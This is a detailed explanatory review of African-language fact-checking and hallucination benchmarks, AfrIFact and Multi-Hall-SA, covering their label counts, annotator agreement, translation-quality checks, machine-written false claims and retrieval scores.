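Thorne and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they trained their first system, and they filled the gap with either a random sentence from Wikipedia or a sentence from the page that most resembled the claim. The system trained with random sentences scored higher when it was given the correct evidence for the other two labels (88.00% compared with 80.82%), but lower when it also had to find the correct evidence itself (23.53% compared with 32.57%). A real search seldom returns something completely unrelated, so training with random sentences was easier but prepared the system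 poorly for the evidence it would retrieve.

### Size and splits

AfrIFact has 18,256 claims by its builders' count.

| | Health | Culture and news |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per language | 848 | 810 (Hausa: 828) |
| SUPPORTS, all languages | 3,124 | 3,062 |
| REFUTES, all languages | 3,113 | 2,721 |
| NEI, all languages | 3,091 | 3,178 |
| Stated total | 9,328 | 8,928 |

The total includes each health claim eleven times, once per language. With each claim counted once, the health and culture-and-news parts contain 9,776 claims. In the culture-and-news part, the label counts for each language add up to three more than the stated total. Igbo and Twi also have identical counts for all three labels, which is unlikely for separately written claims and may be a copying error. Neither problem matters much overall.

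The uneven labels affect how to interpret a score. A program that always answered NEI would be right on about 40% of the Hausa culture-and-news claims and a third of the Oromo ones, so an accuracy of 45% would be less impressive in Hausa than in Oromo.

Benchmark builders divide their claims into a training split for teaching a model, a validation split for choosing settings and examples, and a test split for the final score. Azime and colleagues put most of their claims in the test split. Their published scores for GPT-5.2, which they tested with a single prompt, imply 698 test claims per language for health and 650 for culture and news. That leaves 150 health claims and, in most languages, 160 culture-and-news claims for training and validation together.

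A large test split makes scores less dependent on luck. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, its score on 650 claims will usually fall within about four points of that. On 100 claims, the margin would be about ten points, which is too wide to tell many models apart.

AfrIFact's small training split limits what developers can do with the data. It has about 3,400 claims for training and validation in all eleven languages combined, while FEVER has 145,449 training claims in one language. Azime and colleagues say they lacked the resources for more and wanted to leave better fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) to other researchers.

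### The people who did the work

The project employed 30 annotators, 10 language coordinators, two administrative assistants and three meta-annotators, who presumably reviewed the others' work. Each African language had three native speakers as annotators and one coordinator with experience in data annotation and research. The teams' backgrounds were mostly in linguistics, translation, education and language studies, with some journalism and computer science.

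Everyone received training in fact-checking, along with written and video instructions for the tools. Annotators then completed trial tasks, which coordinators reviewed before letting the annotators start. The annotators signed contracts that set out their pay and the purpose of the data, and Azime and colleagues say the pay followed international wage standards. Funding for the dataset came from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets in places and languages that have few, and from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm.

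FEVER had 50 annotators, all native speakers of American English. AfrIFact had three per language, who would each have written about 270 culture-and-news claims if they shared the work equally. One person's habits, such as always changing a date to make a REFUTES claim, could therefore appear in a third of a language's data.

Each team of annotators lives in a single country where people speak the language they worked in. The Swahili team is from Kenya and the Hausa team is from Nigeria, although people also speak Swahili across East Africa and in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Hausa in Niger, Chad, Cameroon and Benin. Annotators in Tanzania or Niger might have rejected different documents as not relevant enough to the region, and written about different details in the ones they kept.

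## How can the builders tell that labels and translations are sound?

Builders of a new benchmark have no answer key to check its labels against, but they can have several people label the same claims separately and measure how often the labels match. If they translate the claims, they also need to check that each translation keeps the meaning its label depends on. Azime and colleagues checked both the labels and the translations for AfrIFact.

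### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who picked labels at random would still match some of the time. A kappa score removes the agreement that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

AfrIFact reports agreement separately for each label, based on whether each annotator chose that label, such as REFUTES, or something else. If two annotators each use REFUTES for a third of the claims, by chance they would both choose it for 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the claims and both choose something else for 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Chance agreement is therefore 5/9, or about 56%. A kappa of 0.82 means that agreement beyond chance is 82% of the remaining 4/9, so raw agreement would be about 92%.

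The same raw agreement gives a much lower kappa when a label is rare. If annotators chose a label for only 5% of claims, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so a raw agreement of 92% would give a kappa of 0.16. AfrIFact doesn't have this problem because each label covers about a quarter to two fifths of the claims in every language.

Researchers use several versions of this calculation. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and estimates chance agreement from how often each used the label, so for a team of three, researchers average the values for the three pairs. Fleiss' kappa works for any number of annotators and pools their labels to estimate chance agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead of agreement and can handle claims that some annotators skipped. In AfrIFact's culture-and-news results, the three measures never differ by more than 0.01.

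### AfrIFact's agreement figures

For the English health claims, Fleiss' kappa ranges from 0.74 to 0.82 depending on the label. This means that for roughly 8% to 12% of the claims, two annotators would disagree about whether a given label applied. Kappa varies much more for the culture-and-news claims.

| Language | SUPPORTS | REFUTES | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shona | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Yoruba | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
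| Oromo | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Amharic | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Swahili | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Hausa | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Wolof | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Twi | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| isiZulu | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Igbo | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Two Igbo annotators would disagree on whether REFUTES applies for about 15% of claims, compared with less than 0.5% for two Shona annotators. In Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Twi and Yoruba, agreement is lower for REFUTES than for the other two labels, which is consistent with refuted claims being difficult to write.

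AfrIFact's three labels are about equally common, so averaging a language's three per-label kappas gives roughly its overall kappa. This average is about 0.75 for Igbo and 0.97 for Shona, and for every language it is above the 0.68 that Thorne and colleagues reported for FEVER. AfrIFact's annotators weren't necessarily more careful, because they compared each claim with one document, while FEVER's annotators could also draw on linked pages and so had more to disagree about.

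An agreement score of 0.99 deserves as much scrutiny as one of 0.67. The Shona team may have written unusually clear claims, but its score would also be this high if the annotators had discussed difficult claims before recording their labels.

### What agreement can't show

Agreement between annotators can come from a shared mistake. AfrIFact's three annotators for each language had the same training and coordinator. If a coordinator had wrongly taught them to treat every list as complete, all three would have labelled "Traders sell salt at Kofa Market" as REFUTES instead of NEI. Kappa would be 1 for such claims, even though every label would be wrong under the written guide.

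Easy claims also raise kappa. Suppose annotators agree on 98% of easy claims and 70% of difficult ones, and use the three labels equally often. With equal numbers of easy and difficult claims, their kappa would be 0.76. If four fifths of the claims were easy, it would be 0.89, even though the annotators were no more careful. A builder could therefore raise a benchmark's kappa by dropping the difficult claims, which often best distinguish reliable models from unreliable ones.

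Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for errors that had survived such checks in 14 published fact-checking benchmarks. They had four language models label 1,749 items and selected the 40% on which at least one model disagreed with the published label. Model judges then examined the reasoning behind the disagreements, and the team kept the 344 items where the judges found no fault in it. Two of the researchers reviewed each of these, taking about four minutes per item. The published label was wrong in 117 cases, the item was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in the other 68.

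At least 6.7% of the items were therefore mislabelled, and at least 9.1% were ambiguous. The true shares could be higher, because the reviewers would not have seen errors that the models shared with the original annotators. The reviewers also found the work hard, and agreed on only 52.4% of the items in their first round.

When Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, the ranking of nine models changed. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to verify facts, fell from second place to fifth, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. All nine scores rose by about 8 to 13 points. Part of that rise comes from the method, which changes a label only to one that a language model had chosen. The team did not rank the four models that had picked out the items, but two of them also came from OpenAI, so o1 may still have had a small advantage.

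If AfrIFact had the same error rate, about 44 of the 650 culture-and-news test claims in each language would be mislabeled, and a model that judged every claim correctly would score about 93%. Nobody has measured AfrIFact's actual rate. The same method would be less reliable in Wolof or Twi, because a model that reads a language poorly will flag many correct labels as wrong. For the health claims, builders could run it in English and copy any corrections into the other ten languages.

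### Checking the translations

The agreement figures for the health claims don't cover the translations, because annotators labelled those claims in English. Suppose a page says that most people with cholera have mild symptoms, and annotators label a claim to that effect SUPPORTS. If a translator writes "severe" instead of "mild" in the Twi claim, the correct Twi label is REFUTES, but the dataset still has SUPPORTS, so a model that understands the Twi and answers REFUTES would be marked wrong.

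Azime and colleagues looked for such errors with SSA-COMET, a program that gives each translation a score between 0 and 1. They scored the translated claims in all ten African languages and the documents in the five languages that AFRIDOC-MT didn't already cover. Translations that scored below 0.6 went back to people, who corrected any that were wrong. The coordinators found that some of the flagged translations needed no correction.

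SSA-COMET is a learned metric, a model trained to predict the scores people would give a translation. Older metrics such as BLEU count the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, so they can penalise a good translation for using different words. *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023) describes an earlier learned metric for African languages, whose scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.441 with human ratings. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they put the translations in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

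Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 63,000 human ratings of machine-translated news sentences in 13 African languages for *SSA-COMET*. Two bilingual native speakers for each language highlighted additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated words, then rated how well each translation kept the meaning, from 0 to 100. For training, the team adjusted the ratings for strict and lenient raters and rescaled them so that 0 is the average of the 800 lowest adjusted ratings and 1 is the average of the 800 highest. A score of 0.6 therefore shows where a translation falls between very bad and very good ones, not that 60% of the meaning survived.

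The best version of SSA-COMET reaches an average correlation of 0.626 with the human ratings when it has a reference translation to compare against, and 0.579 when it doesn't. A version trained to work without references reaches 0.526. The two lower figures are probably the relevant ones for AfrIFact, where the human translation is itself the text to be checked. The correlations also vary widely between languages.

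| AfrIFact language | Human ratings behind SSA-COMET | Correlation without a reference (best version) |
|---|---|---|
| Wolof | Training and testing, from French | 0.69 |
| Twi | Training and testing, from English | 0.66 |
| Amharic | Training and testing, from English | 0.59 |
| Yoruba | Training and testing, from English | 0.53 |
| Hausa | Training and testing, from English | 0.43 |
| Igbo, isiZulu | Training only | – |
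| Oromo, Shona, Swahili | None | – |

Li and colleagues offer no evidence of how well the scores match human judgement for half of AfrIFact's African languages. Their metric correlated poorly with human judgement (0.24) on Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. They attribute this to the underlying language model, which was not trained on any Emakhuwa text. That model covers 76 languages widely spoken in Africa, so the metric should do better on Swahili, at least.

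Li and colleagues left Igbo and isiZulu out of testing because the two raters' scores for each language correlated too weakly (0.25 in Igbo and 0.11 in isiZulu, compared with 0.77 in Twi). The raters may have been careless, but the machine translations into isiZulu were also generally good, and people find it hard to rank translations of similar quality. The same difficulty could affect AfrIFact. SSA-COMET's published correlations come from translations by as many as six systems of very different quality, while expert translators produced AfrIFact's translations. Among mostly good translations, the metric's correlation with human judgement would probably be lower than in the table.

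The AfrIFact team presumably scored its health documents in pieces, since they average 28 sentences, or roughly 600 English words. Alabi and colleagues couldn't use the older AfriCOMET metric to evaluate machine translations of whole documents, because its underlying model reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and SSA-COMET builds on a model from the same family. Checking sentences separately can't reveal that a translator used two names for the same disease, which could confuse a reader who has to combine those sentences to judge a claim.

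False alarms take up some of the coordinators' time, but missed errors are more serious because they stay in the benchmark. SSA-COMET predicts how well a translation keeps the meaning overall, and a long sentence with one wrong number may keep most of it. Such a translation could score above 0.6 and never reach a coordinator. To estimate how often this happened, speakers of each language would have to review a random sample of the translations that passed, because counting false alarms doesn't help.

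A full review by native speakers is slower, but one found problems in FLORES, a much better-known multilingual test set for machine translation. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024) describes how native speakers reviewed and corrected the Hausa, Sepedi, Xitsonga and isiZulu parts. The researchers found no earlier published work that carefully reviewed FLORES and tried to correct its mistakes, although users had already reported other problems on the project's public pages, including Mandarin text in place of Cantonese.

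Builders could also use a general language model to choose which translations to review. In tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given five rated examples, reached an average correlation of 0.603 without a reference translation, slightly better than SSA-COMET. Newer models may do better, but they cost far more to run than a small metric.

The most direct test would replace translation scores with labels from people who speak the language. Twi speakers, for example, could label a sample of the translated claims using only the translated documents. If their labels matched the English ones about as often as the English annotators matched each other, the translations would be good enough for the benchmark. This test would also catch errors in the translated documents and show whether an accurate but clumsy translation had made a claim harder to judge.

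### Irregularities in the published counts

The label counts in AfrIFact's culture-and-news part add up to three more than the stated total in every language. For Amharic, they add up to 813 instead of 810. Because the surplus is always three, it probably has a single cause, such as three example claims per language that were included in only one of the counts. The health counts add up correctly.

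Igbo and Twi have identical label counts, but the results suggest that at least their test splits differ. One model that Azime and colleagues trained on AfrIFact seems to have answered NEI to nearly every culture-and-news claim, since its accuracy in each language is close to that language's share of NEI claims. It scored 31.69% in Igbo and 30.62% in Twi, or 206 and 199 correct answers out of 650 test claims in each language. The total label counts could still match if the Twi training and validation splits had seven more NEI claims than the Igbo ones, but a copying error seems at least as likely.

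The agreement values for English and isiZulu are also identical except for a 0.01 difference on one label, although the two languages have different claims. Azime and colleagues list a team of annotators for each African language but none for English, so it isn't clear who labelled the English culture-and-news claims. Some of the average agreement values in the main text don't match the detailed values for each language.

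The paper's third version, from 22 October 2026, still has these irregularities. A May 2026 copy of Azime and colleagues' dataset page has the same uncorrected label counts. These irregularities do not show that any individual label is wrong. Users who accept the dataset's access conditions can determine the correct counts by downloading the files and counting the claims. The agreement values are harder to check because doing so requires each annotator's separate labels, not just the final ones.

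## Can a language model write the false claims instead?

Refuted claims seem to have been the hardest for AfrIFact's annotators to write. A language model can produce one in seconds by changing a detail in a true claim, which is how Ralethe and Buys built Multi-Hall-SA. Multi-Hall-SA tests whether models can detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported, and pairs each claim in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi or Sesotho with the same claim in English.

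### From a government page to a false claim

The claims come from the South African government's services website, which covers subjects such as driving licences, business procedures and citizenship. Professionals translate its pages, so the same information exists in several languages.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the false claims in two steps. It first compared two language versions of a page, such as English and isiZulu, and listed five to seven facts that appeared in both, with the matching sentence from each. It then changed one detail of a fact, making the same change in both languages. The detail could be a date or period, an organisation or person, a number, or a place. Claude could write one false claim for each of these types of detail in a sentence, so a sentence with all four could yield four false claims.

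The paper gives an example of each kind.

| Detail changed | True claim | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The UIF must be claimed within six months of becoming unemployed. | "two years" |
| Entity | The Department of Home Affairs issues identity documents. | "Department of Social Development" |
| Number | Employers and employees each contribute 1% of the employee's salary to the UIF. | "3.5%" |
| Place | SASSA offices in Pretoria process social grant applications. | "Durban" |

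The UIF is South Africa's unemployment insurance fund, and SASSA is its social security agency. In Sepedi, the false claim about identity documents reads "Kgoro ya Tlhabollo ya Leago e ntšha dipampiri tša boitsebišo."

The finished benchmark has 1,750 true and 1,750 false claims per language. The false claims are 486 entity errors, 474 place errors, 412 time errors and 378 number errors. The counts differ because the pages mention departments and offices more often than figures.

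The main test is closed-book. A model is given the claim and the name of its language, but not the government page, and must answer "factual" or "hallucination". There is no NEI label, so a model whose training data didn't include the rule about identity documents has to guess.

### What the annotators checked

Two annotators for each African language checked 500 pairs of English and African-language claims, 100 of them originals and 100 with each kind of error. Their mean kappa was 0.83. Where the annotators agreed, 97.2% of the originals were accurate, 94.8% of the altered claims had the intended kind of error, and 96.3% had the same change in both languages. If that last rate holds for all 1,750 false claims, about 65 of them differ between the two languages, too few to explain a large gap in scores.

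The annotators agreed on 98.15% of the 2,000 pairs, but this includes 158 pairs that both rejected as wrong or misaligned. Ralethe and Buys don't say whether they removed these pairs. If the unchecked pairs are similar, roughly one in 13 is wrong or misaligned.

Some faults could also have passed the check, because the published protocol doesn't require annotators to confirm that the altered version is false. They confirm only that the original is accurate and that the altered version contains exactly one change of the intended kind. The Durban claim is an example. SASSA has offices in many cities, and GroundUp's *SASSA crackdown overwhelms KZN offices* describes people queuing to apply for child support grants at SASSA's branch in KwaMashu, Durban. The claim is therefore true, but the benchmark labels it a hallucination. Human writers make the same mistake when they change a detail that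 can have more than one right answer.

The claim about the six-month deadline has the opposite problem. Parliament of South Africa's *Unemployment Insurance Amendment Act, 2016* (2017) extended the deadline to 12 months, and Mywage's *Unemployment Benefits*, a guide updated in November 2025, also lists 12. But the South African Government's *UIF unemployment benefits* page still lists six. SUPPORTS would be the correct label if models were given that page. In this test, they must judge whether the claim is accurate without it, so a model that applies the current law should reject the claim, and the benchmark would mark that answer wrong.

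Two of the four published examples therefore have doubtful labels. The examples may not be typical, but both problems could affect many claims about offices and deadlines.

### How four open models scored

Ralethe and Buys tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training). They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged claims that were altered) and recall (the share of altered claims that the model flagged). The second number in each cell is the score when the model also received background facts.

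| Model | English | isiZulu | isiXhosa | Sepedi | Sesotho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 86.4 / 91.4 | 75.1 / 87.3 | 78.1 / 89.1 | 71.3 / 85.5 | 73.2 / 86.4 |
| Aya-101 (11B) | 78.2 / 83.7 | 70.3 / 79.5 | 73.2 / 81.4 | 67.2 / 77.9 | 69.1 / 78.7 |
| T0++ (11B) | 76.2 / 82.2 | 64.4 / 77.9 | 68.2 / 80.2 | 59.1 / 74.6 | 62.3 / 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 72.3 / 76.8 | 55.4 / 64.8 | 59.2 / 68.4 | 51.2 / 62.1 | 53.4 / 63.3 |

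Every model did best in English and worst in Sepedi. Without background facts, the average gap from English ranged from about 9 points in isiXhosa to 16 in Sepedi.

These scores look better than they are, because a program that flagged every claim would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. Without background facts, Llama 3.1 had a lower F1 than that in all four African languages, and T0++ did in three. Llama 3.1 still labelled an average of 64.6% of claims correctly over the five languages, compared with 50% for guessing. Its F1 was low mainly because it flagged too few claims.

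Llama 3.1's F1 score for detecting hallucinations fell from 72 in English to an average of 55 in the African languages. The paper's headline result presents this relative drop as models detecting up to 23.6% fewer hallucinations, but F1 also depends on false alarms. A more direct measure is the share of false claims that a model caught in English but missed in the African language. This share averaged 21.4%, ranging from 17.3% in isiXhosa to 24.9% in Sepedi.

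The models flagged a claim in English but accepted it in the African language 14.6% of the time, and did the reverse only 4.7% of the time. Ralethe and Buys conclude that the models are more sceptical in English. But the models may instead answer "factual" by default when they can't follow a sentence. A "not enough information" option would have given them another way to respond.

They report scores by kind of error for only two of the models. These are Gemma 3's F1 scores:

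| Detail changed | English | African languages | African languages, with background facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 89.3 | 83.1 | 89.5 |
| Time | 85.3 | 72.4 | 85.6 |
| Place | 83.5 | 71.4 | 86.7 |
| Entity | 84.1 | 68.3 | 87.2 |

Without background facts, the gap from English is about 6 points for numbers and 16 for entities, and Aya-101 shows a similar pattern. Ralethe and Buys suggest that mathematical concepts carry over between languages. A simpler explanation is that "3.5%" looks the same in English and isiXhosa, while a department's name changes completely. This can't explain everything, because place errors have a 12-point gap even though "Durban" also stays the same in the Sesotho example.

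### What the background facts contained

The background facts came from a knowledge base that Ralethe and Buys had built earlier from ConceptNet (a collection of common-sense relations) and DBpedia (which extracts facts from Wikipedia). It stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Pretoria, IsA, City". It has about 127,000 triples in English and between 72,000 and 98,000 in each African language. For each claim, a program looked up the entities mentioned, followed links to related ones, and gave the model up to five triples in the claim's language.

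Some triples almost settle whether a claim is true. The paper's sample prompt includes the claim that the Department of Social Development issues identity documents, and a triple indicating that Home Affairs handles them. Other triples help much less, such as one recording that the UIF provides unemployment insurance when the question is whether workers contribute 1% or 3.5% of their salary. About 88% of the entities in the claims appear in the knowledge base, but this doesn't show how often it contained the detail that Claude had changed. Consistent with these examples, the triples raised Gemma 3's F1 in the African languages by 19 points on entity errors and by 6 on number errors.

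According to the paper, the triples reduced the gap between English and the other languages by 59.4% on average, but the published scores imply a reduction of about half, from 12.6 points to 6.4. The gap shrank more for Gemma 3 (from 12 points to about 4) than for Llama 3.1 (from 17.5 to 12).

Ralethe and Buys describe these results as an upper bound because they regard their retrieval as nearly perfect. A real system would sometimes fetch the wrong facts, or search a collection that is incomplete or covers other subjects. But the results are at most an upper bound for systems that use these triples. A model that could read the original government page might do better, because it would have the sentence each claim came from.

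### Are machine-made errors like real ones?

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish natural errors, which models make while doing an ordinary task, from synthetic errors, which a builder creates on purpose. The builder can decide how many synthetic errors of each kind to include, but these errors may carry traces of how they were made.

Natural errors can be slow to collect. Annotators for *HalluPeer* (2026), which is about false statements in reviews of scientific papers, found 20 in 1,161 genuine reviews. At that rate, finding 1,750 would mean reading about 100,000 reviews. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) instead had GPT-5-mini write 5,000 false answers in each of 215 languages, more than a million in all. They had planned to cover 306 languages but ran short of resources. Checking the output is harder to scale up, and they evaluated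 models in only four languages, all European.

The main risk is that synthetic errors are too easy to detect. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tested whether models could find the wrong words in long image captions, using both synthetic and real errors. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.64 on synthetic errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both, so the synthetic errors were still useful for comparing them.

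Model rankings sometimes change when a language model writes the test. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two English reading tests and kept only the valid items. Language researchers often preferred the new versions to the human-written originals, but models generally scored higher on the new ones. On the negation test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 69.8% on the original to 84.1% on the new version, which moved it from last of five models to first.

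The best evidence for synthetic errors also comes from *HalluPeer*. A model trained only on synthetic errors found all 20 real ones, but with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. Similar detectors did about as well when a different model had inserted the errors, so they had not just learned patterns specific to one model. However, these detectors were trained on thousands of synthetic examples, while the models in Multi-Hall-SA had none to learn from.

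Each false claim in Multi-Hall-SA also has only one wrong detail, which is always a time, entity, number or place. Ralethe and Buys acknowledge that real errors are often more complex and build on one another. For example, a chatbot might describe the right department but leave out a condition, or combine the rules for two different grants, and Multi-Hall-SA has no claims like these.

The gap between English and the African languages is probably more reliable than the scores themselves, because the false claims contain the same changes in both. If a single wrong detail is easy to spot, it should be easy to spot in either language. But if Claude's edits were clumsier in isiZulu than in English, a model could catch some of the isiZulu false claims by their awkward grammar, and the real gap would be larger than the reported one. Before choosing Claude, Ralethe and Buys confirmed that it could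 answer every question in isiZulu and Sepedi versions of two standard tests. This shows that Claude could read those two languages, but not how well it could write them. They report no such test for isiXhosa or Sesotho.

A benchmark can also favour the model that wrote it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation tests in languages including Bemba and Luo. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked slightly higher on its own texts than on the others'. The bias was larger when the model also did the scoring, but this doesn't affect Multi-Hall-SA, which has fixed labels. Claude edited existing sentences for Multi-Hall-SA instead of writing whole texts, which probably left less room for its own style. None of the four models in the published results is a Claude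 model, but a future Claude score would need more caution.

The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Ralethe and Buys picked small open models so that other researchers could repeat the work. T0++ dates from 2021 and was trained mainly on English text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o both had perfect scores on the two preliminary tests, but the paper doesn't report benchmark results for either. Its results therefore can't show whether larger models have the same gap.

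Builders could also combine the two approaches. Belikova and Rykov describe "semi-natural" benchmarks, in which researchers arrange conditions that make a model likely to err and then collect its mistakes. One such condition is withholding the text a model needs to answer a question. A builder could ask a model about South African services in Sesotho without showing it the pages, then have Sesotho speakers check its answers against them. That would cost more than automatic editing, but the errors would be ones a model had made in Sesotho.

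## Can current systems find the evidence for a claim?

AfrIFact tests two kinds of search: finding the right document in a collection, and finding the right sentences within a document.

### How the search works and how researchers score it

Azime and colleagues mainly tested embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers called a vector. The models are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, ideally even when the languages differ. To search, a program converts the claim and every document into vectors and ranks the documents by their cosine similarity to the claim. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

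BM25 is an older method that matches words and needs no training. It scores a passage by adding up points for each word of the claim that appears in it, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for the passage's length. If the claim is "A blaze destroyed 40 stalls at Kofa Market" and the passage describes "a fire" there, "blaze" adds nothing to the BM25 score, while a good embedding model treats "blaze" and "fire" as nearly equivalent.

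BM25 also depends on consistent typing. Annan, Aziz and Moore (2026), in *MargEmbed-Akan*, found that 181 of 486 Twi test questions contained look-alike characters, such as a Greek epsilon in place of the Twi letter ɛ. Unless a program corrects these first, BM25 treats a word typed with the wrong character as a different word.

Both tests use a score called nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the list. A relevant item at rank *r* adds 1/log2(*r* + 1) to the total, which is then divided by the highest total possible. If only one sentence is relevant, ranking it first scores 1, ranking it second scores about 0.63, and ranking it third scores 0.5. AfrIFact's document test counts only the first ten results (nDCG@10), and its sentence test counts only the first three (nDCG@3).

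### Finding the document

The health documents and claims are the same in all eleven languages, so Azime and colleagues could run the same search under different conditions. In the simplest condition, the model looks for the document that matches each claim only among health documents in the claim's own language. The best model, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, scored 0.63 in English and averaged 0.42 over the ten African languages. A model would get roughly these scores if it always ranked the right document second in English and about fourth in the African languages.

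Even the English score is low, given that the claims come from only 93 documents. Several of these may cover the same disease. Azime and colleagues also don't say whether they searched for evidence on NEI claims, which no document settles.

They then combined the documents in all eleven languages and added the culture-and-news documents. A drop in the score could now come from the many extra irrelevant documents or from a failure to recognise the right document in other languages. To separate these causes, they scored the search in two ways. The first counts all eleven versions of the right document as relevant. The second removes the ten versions in other languages from both the results and the answer key, so the search needs to find only the version in the claim's language, in a collection that is almost as large.

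| Model | Own-language collection | Combined collection, own-language version only | Combined collection, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.61 / 0.42 | 0.23 / 0.11 |
| AfriE5 | 0.59 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.22 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.52 / 0.37 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.58 / 0.32 | 0.53 / 0.30 | 0.21 / 0.11 |

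*The first number in each cell is for English and the second is the African average.*

The larger collection lowers the African average by anywhere from almost nothing to about a third (first two columns). Requiring the other languages usually has a larger effect (last two columns). For multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the African average falls from 0.42 to 0.11.

Small differences between these conditions seem unreliable. Azime and colleagues also tested the combined health documents without the culture-and-news ones. On the own-language version, AfriE5 averaged 0.32 with the health documents alone and 0.36 with the culture-and-news documents added. Adding irrelevant documents can't move the right one up the list, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

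The all-versions score is also hard to interpret. With eleven relevant documents, a search that ranks the own-language version first and finds none of the others in the top ten scores only 0.22, even though it would fully satisfy a Hausa speaker who wanted one good Hausa page. AfriE5's African average is also 0.22, but most of that comes from documents in other languages. Given its score on the own-language version, that version can contribute at most 0.08. For multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the own-language version could contribute up to 0.09 of its 0.11.

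*SHIFT* (2026) finds that multilingual embedding models strongly favour documents in the language of the query. This helps when a useful page exists in the user's language, because the model retrieves few pages in other languages, but it hurts when the only useful page is in English. *SHIFT* reduces the preference without retraining the model, by subtracting an estimate of what a document's language contributes to its vector.

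### What adaptation to African languages adds

In *AfriMTEB and AfriE5*, Uemura, Zhang and Adelani (2025) created AfriE5 by further training multilingual-e5-large-instruct on nine African languages. They machine-translated pairs of English sentences, filtered out poor translations, and included pairs with one sentence in English and the other in an African language. This taught the model to match meanings across languages, which the all-versions score measures. AfriE5's average on that score for African languages is about twice the original model's.

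AfriE5 also improved in Shona, Twi and Wolof, which were not among the training languages. Its all-versions score was 0.22 in Shona and 0.17 in Wolof, compared with 0.12 in both for the original model. But when only the own-language version counted, AfriE5 did worse than the original model in the combined collection, perhaps because it had become more likely to rank documents in other languages highly.

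Increasing model size helped much less. Qwen3-Embedding-8B has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest Qwen3 model, but its all-versions African average was 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the smallest. Size mattered more on Belebele, a set of parallel reading passages that Uemura and colleagues also used to measure retrieval in nine African languages. On a scale of 0 to 100, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3, the largest 68.3 and AfriE5 77.7.

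Annan and colleagues tested a problem that is more common in practice, where the question is in Twi and the answer is in English. Native speakers wrote the 1,221 questions, and each model searched 5,357 English Wikipedia passages for the one that answered each question. AfriE5 and Google's gemini-embedding-001 both scored 0.67, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 0.53. With English translations of the same questions, the embedding models scored between 0.82 and 0.87. These scores are much higher than AfrIFact's all-versions scores, partly because each question has only one relevant passage. Training AfriE5 on machine-translated questions for 34 minutes on one graphics processor raised its Twi score from 0.67 to 0.72.

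AfrIFact's document results cover only open models, and none of the newest ones. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) reports that Google's newer model scores 93.81 on Belebele, but that score covers a broad set of languages, not just African ones. Current systems may therefore do better on AfrIFact than the models it tested.

Documents about culture and news were easier to find than health documents. In the combined collection, multilingual-e5-large-instruct averaged 0.53 across the African languages for culture and news, compared with 0.42 for health when only the version in the claim's own language counted as correct. It scored 0.74 in English, but on different documents.

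### Finding the sentences

In the second test, the system already has the right document and ranks its sentences. The health documents average 28 sentences, so a random ranking would score about 0.08 if only one sentence were relevant.

| Method | Health: English | Health: African average | Culture and news: English | Culture and news: African average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
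| AfriE5 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

For health claims, AfriE5 had the highest average score across the African languages, 0.41, about half the English scores. Its top three sentences included 82% of the evidence in English but 46% on average in the African languages. A checker given only those three sentences would often lack the evidence it needed.

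BM25 has the highest average across the African languages for culture and news, ahead of every embedding model, and comes first in all ten languages except Oromo and Yoruba. One likely reason is that annotators wrote these claims while looking at the document, so they reused its names, dates and phrases. A rumour on social media might share fewer words with the page that confirms or refutes it, and BM25 would then lose much of its advantage.

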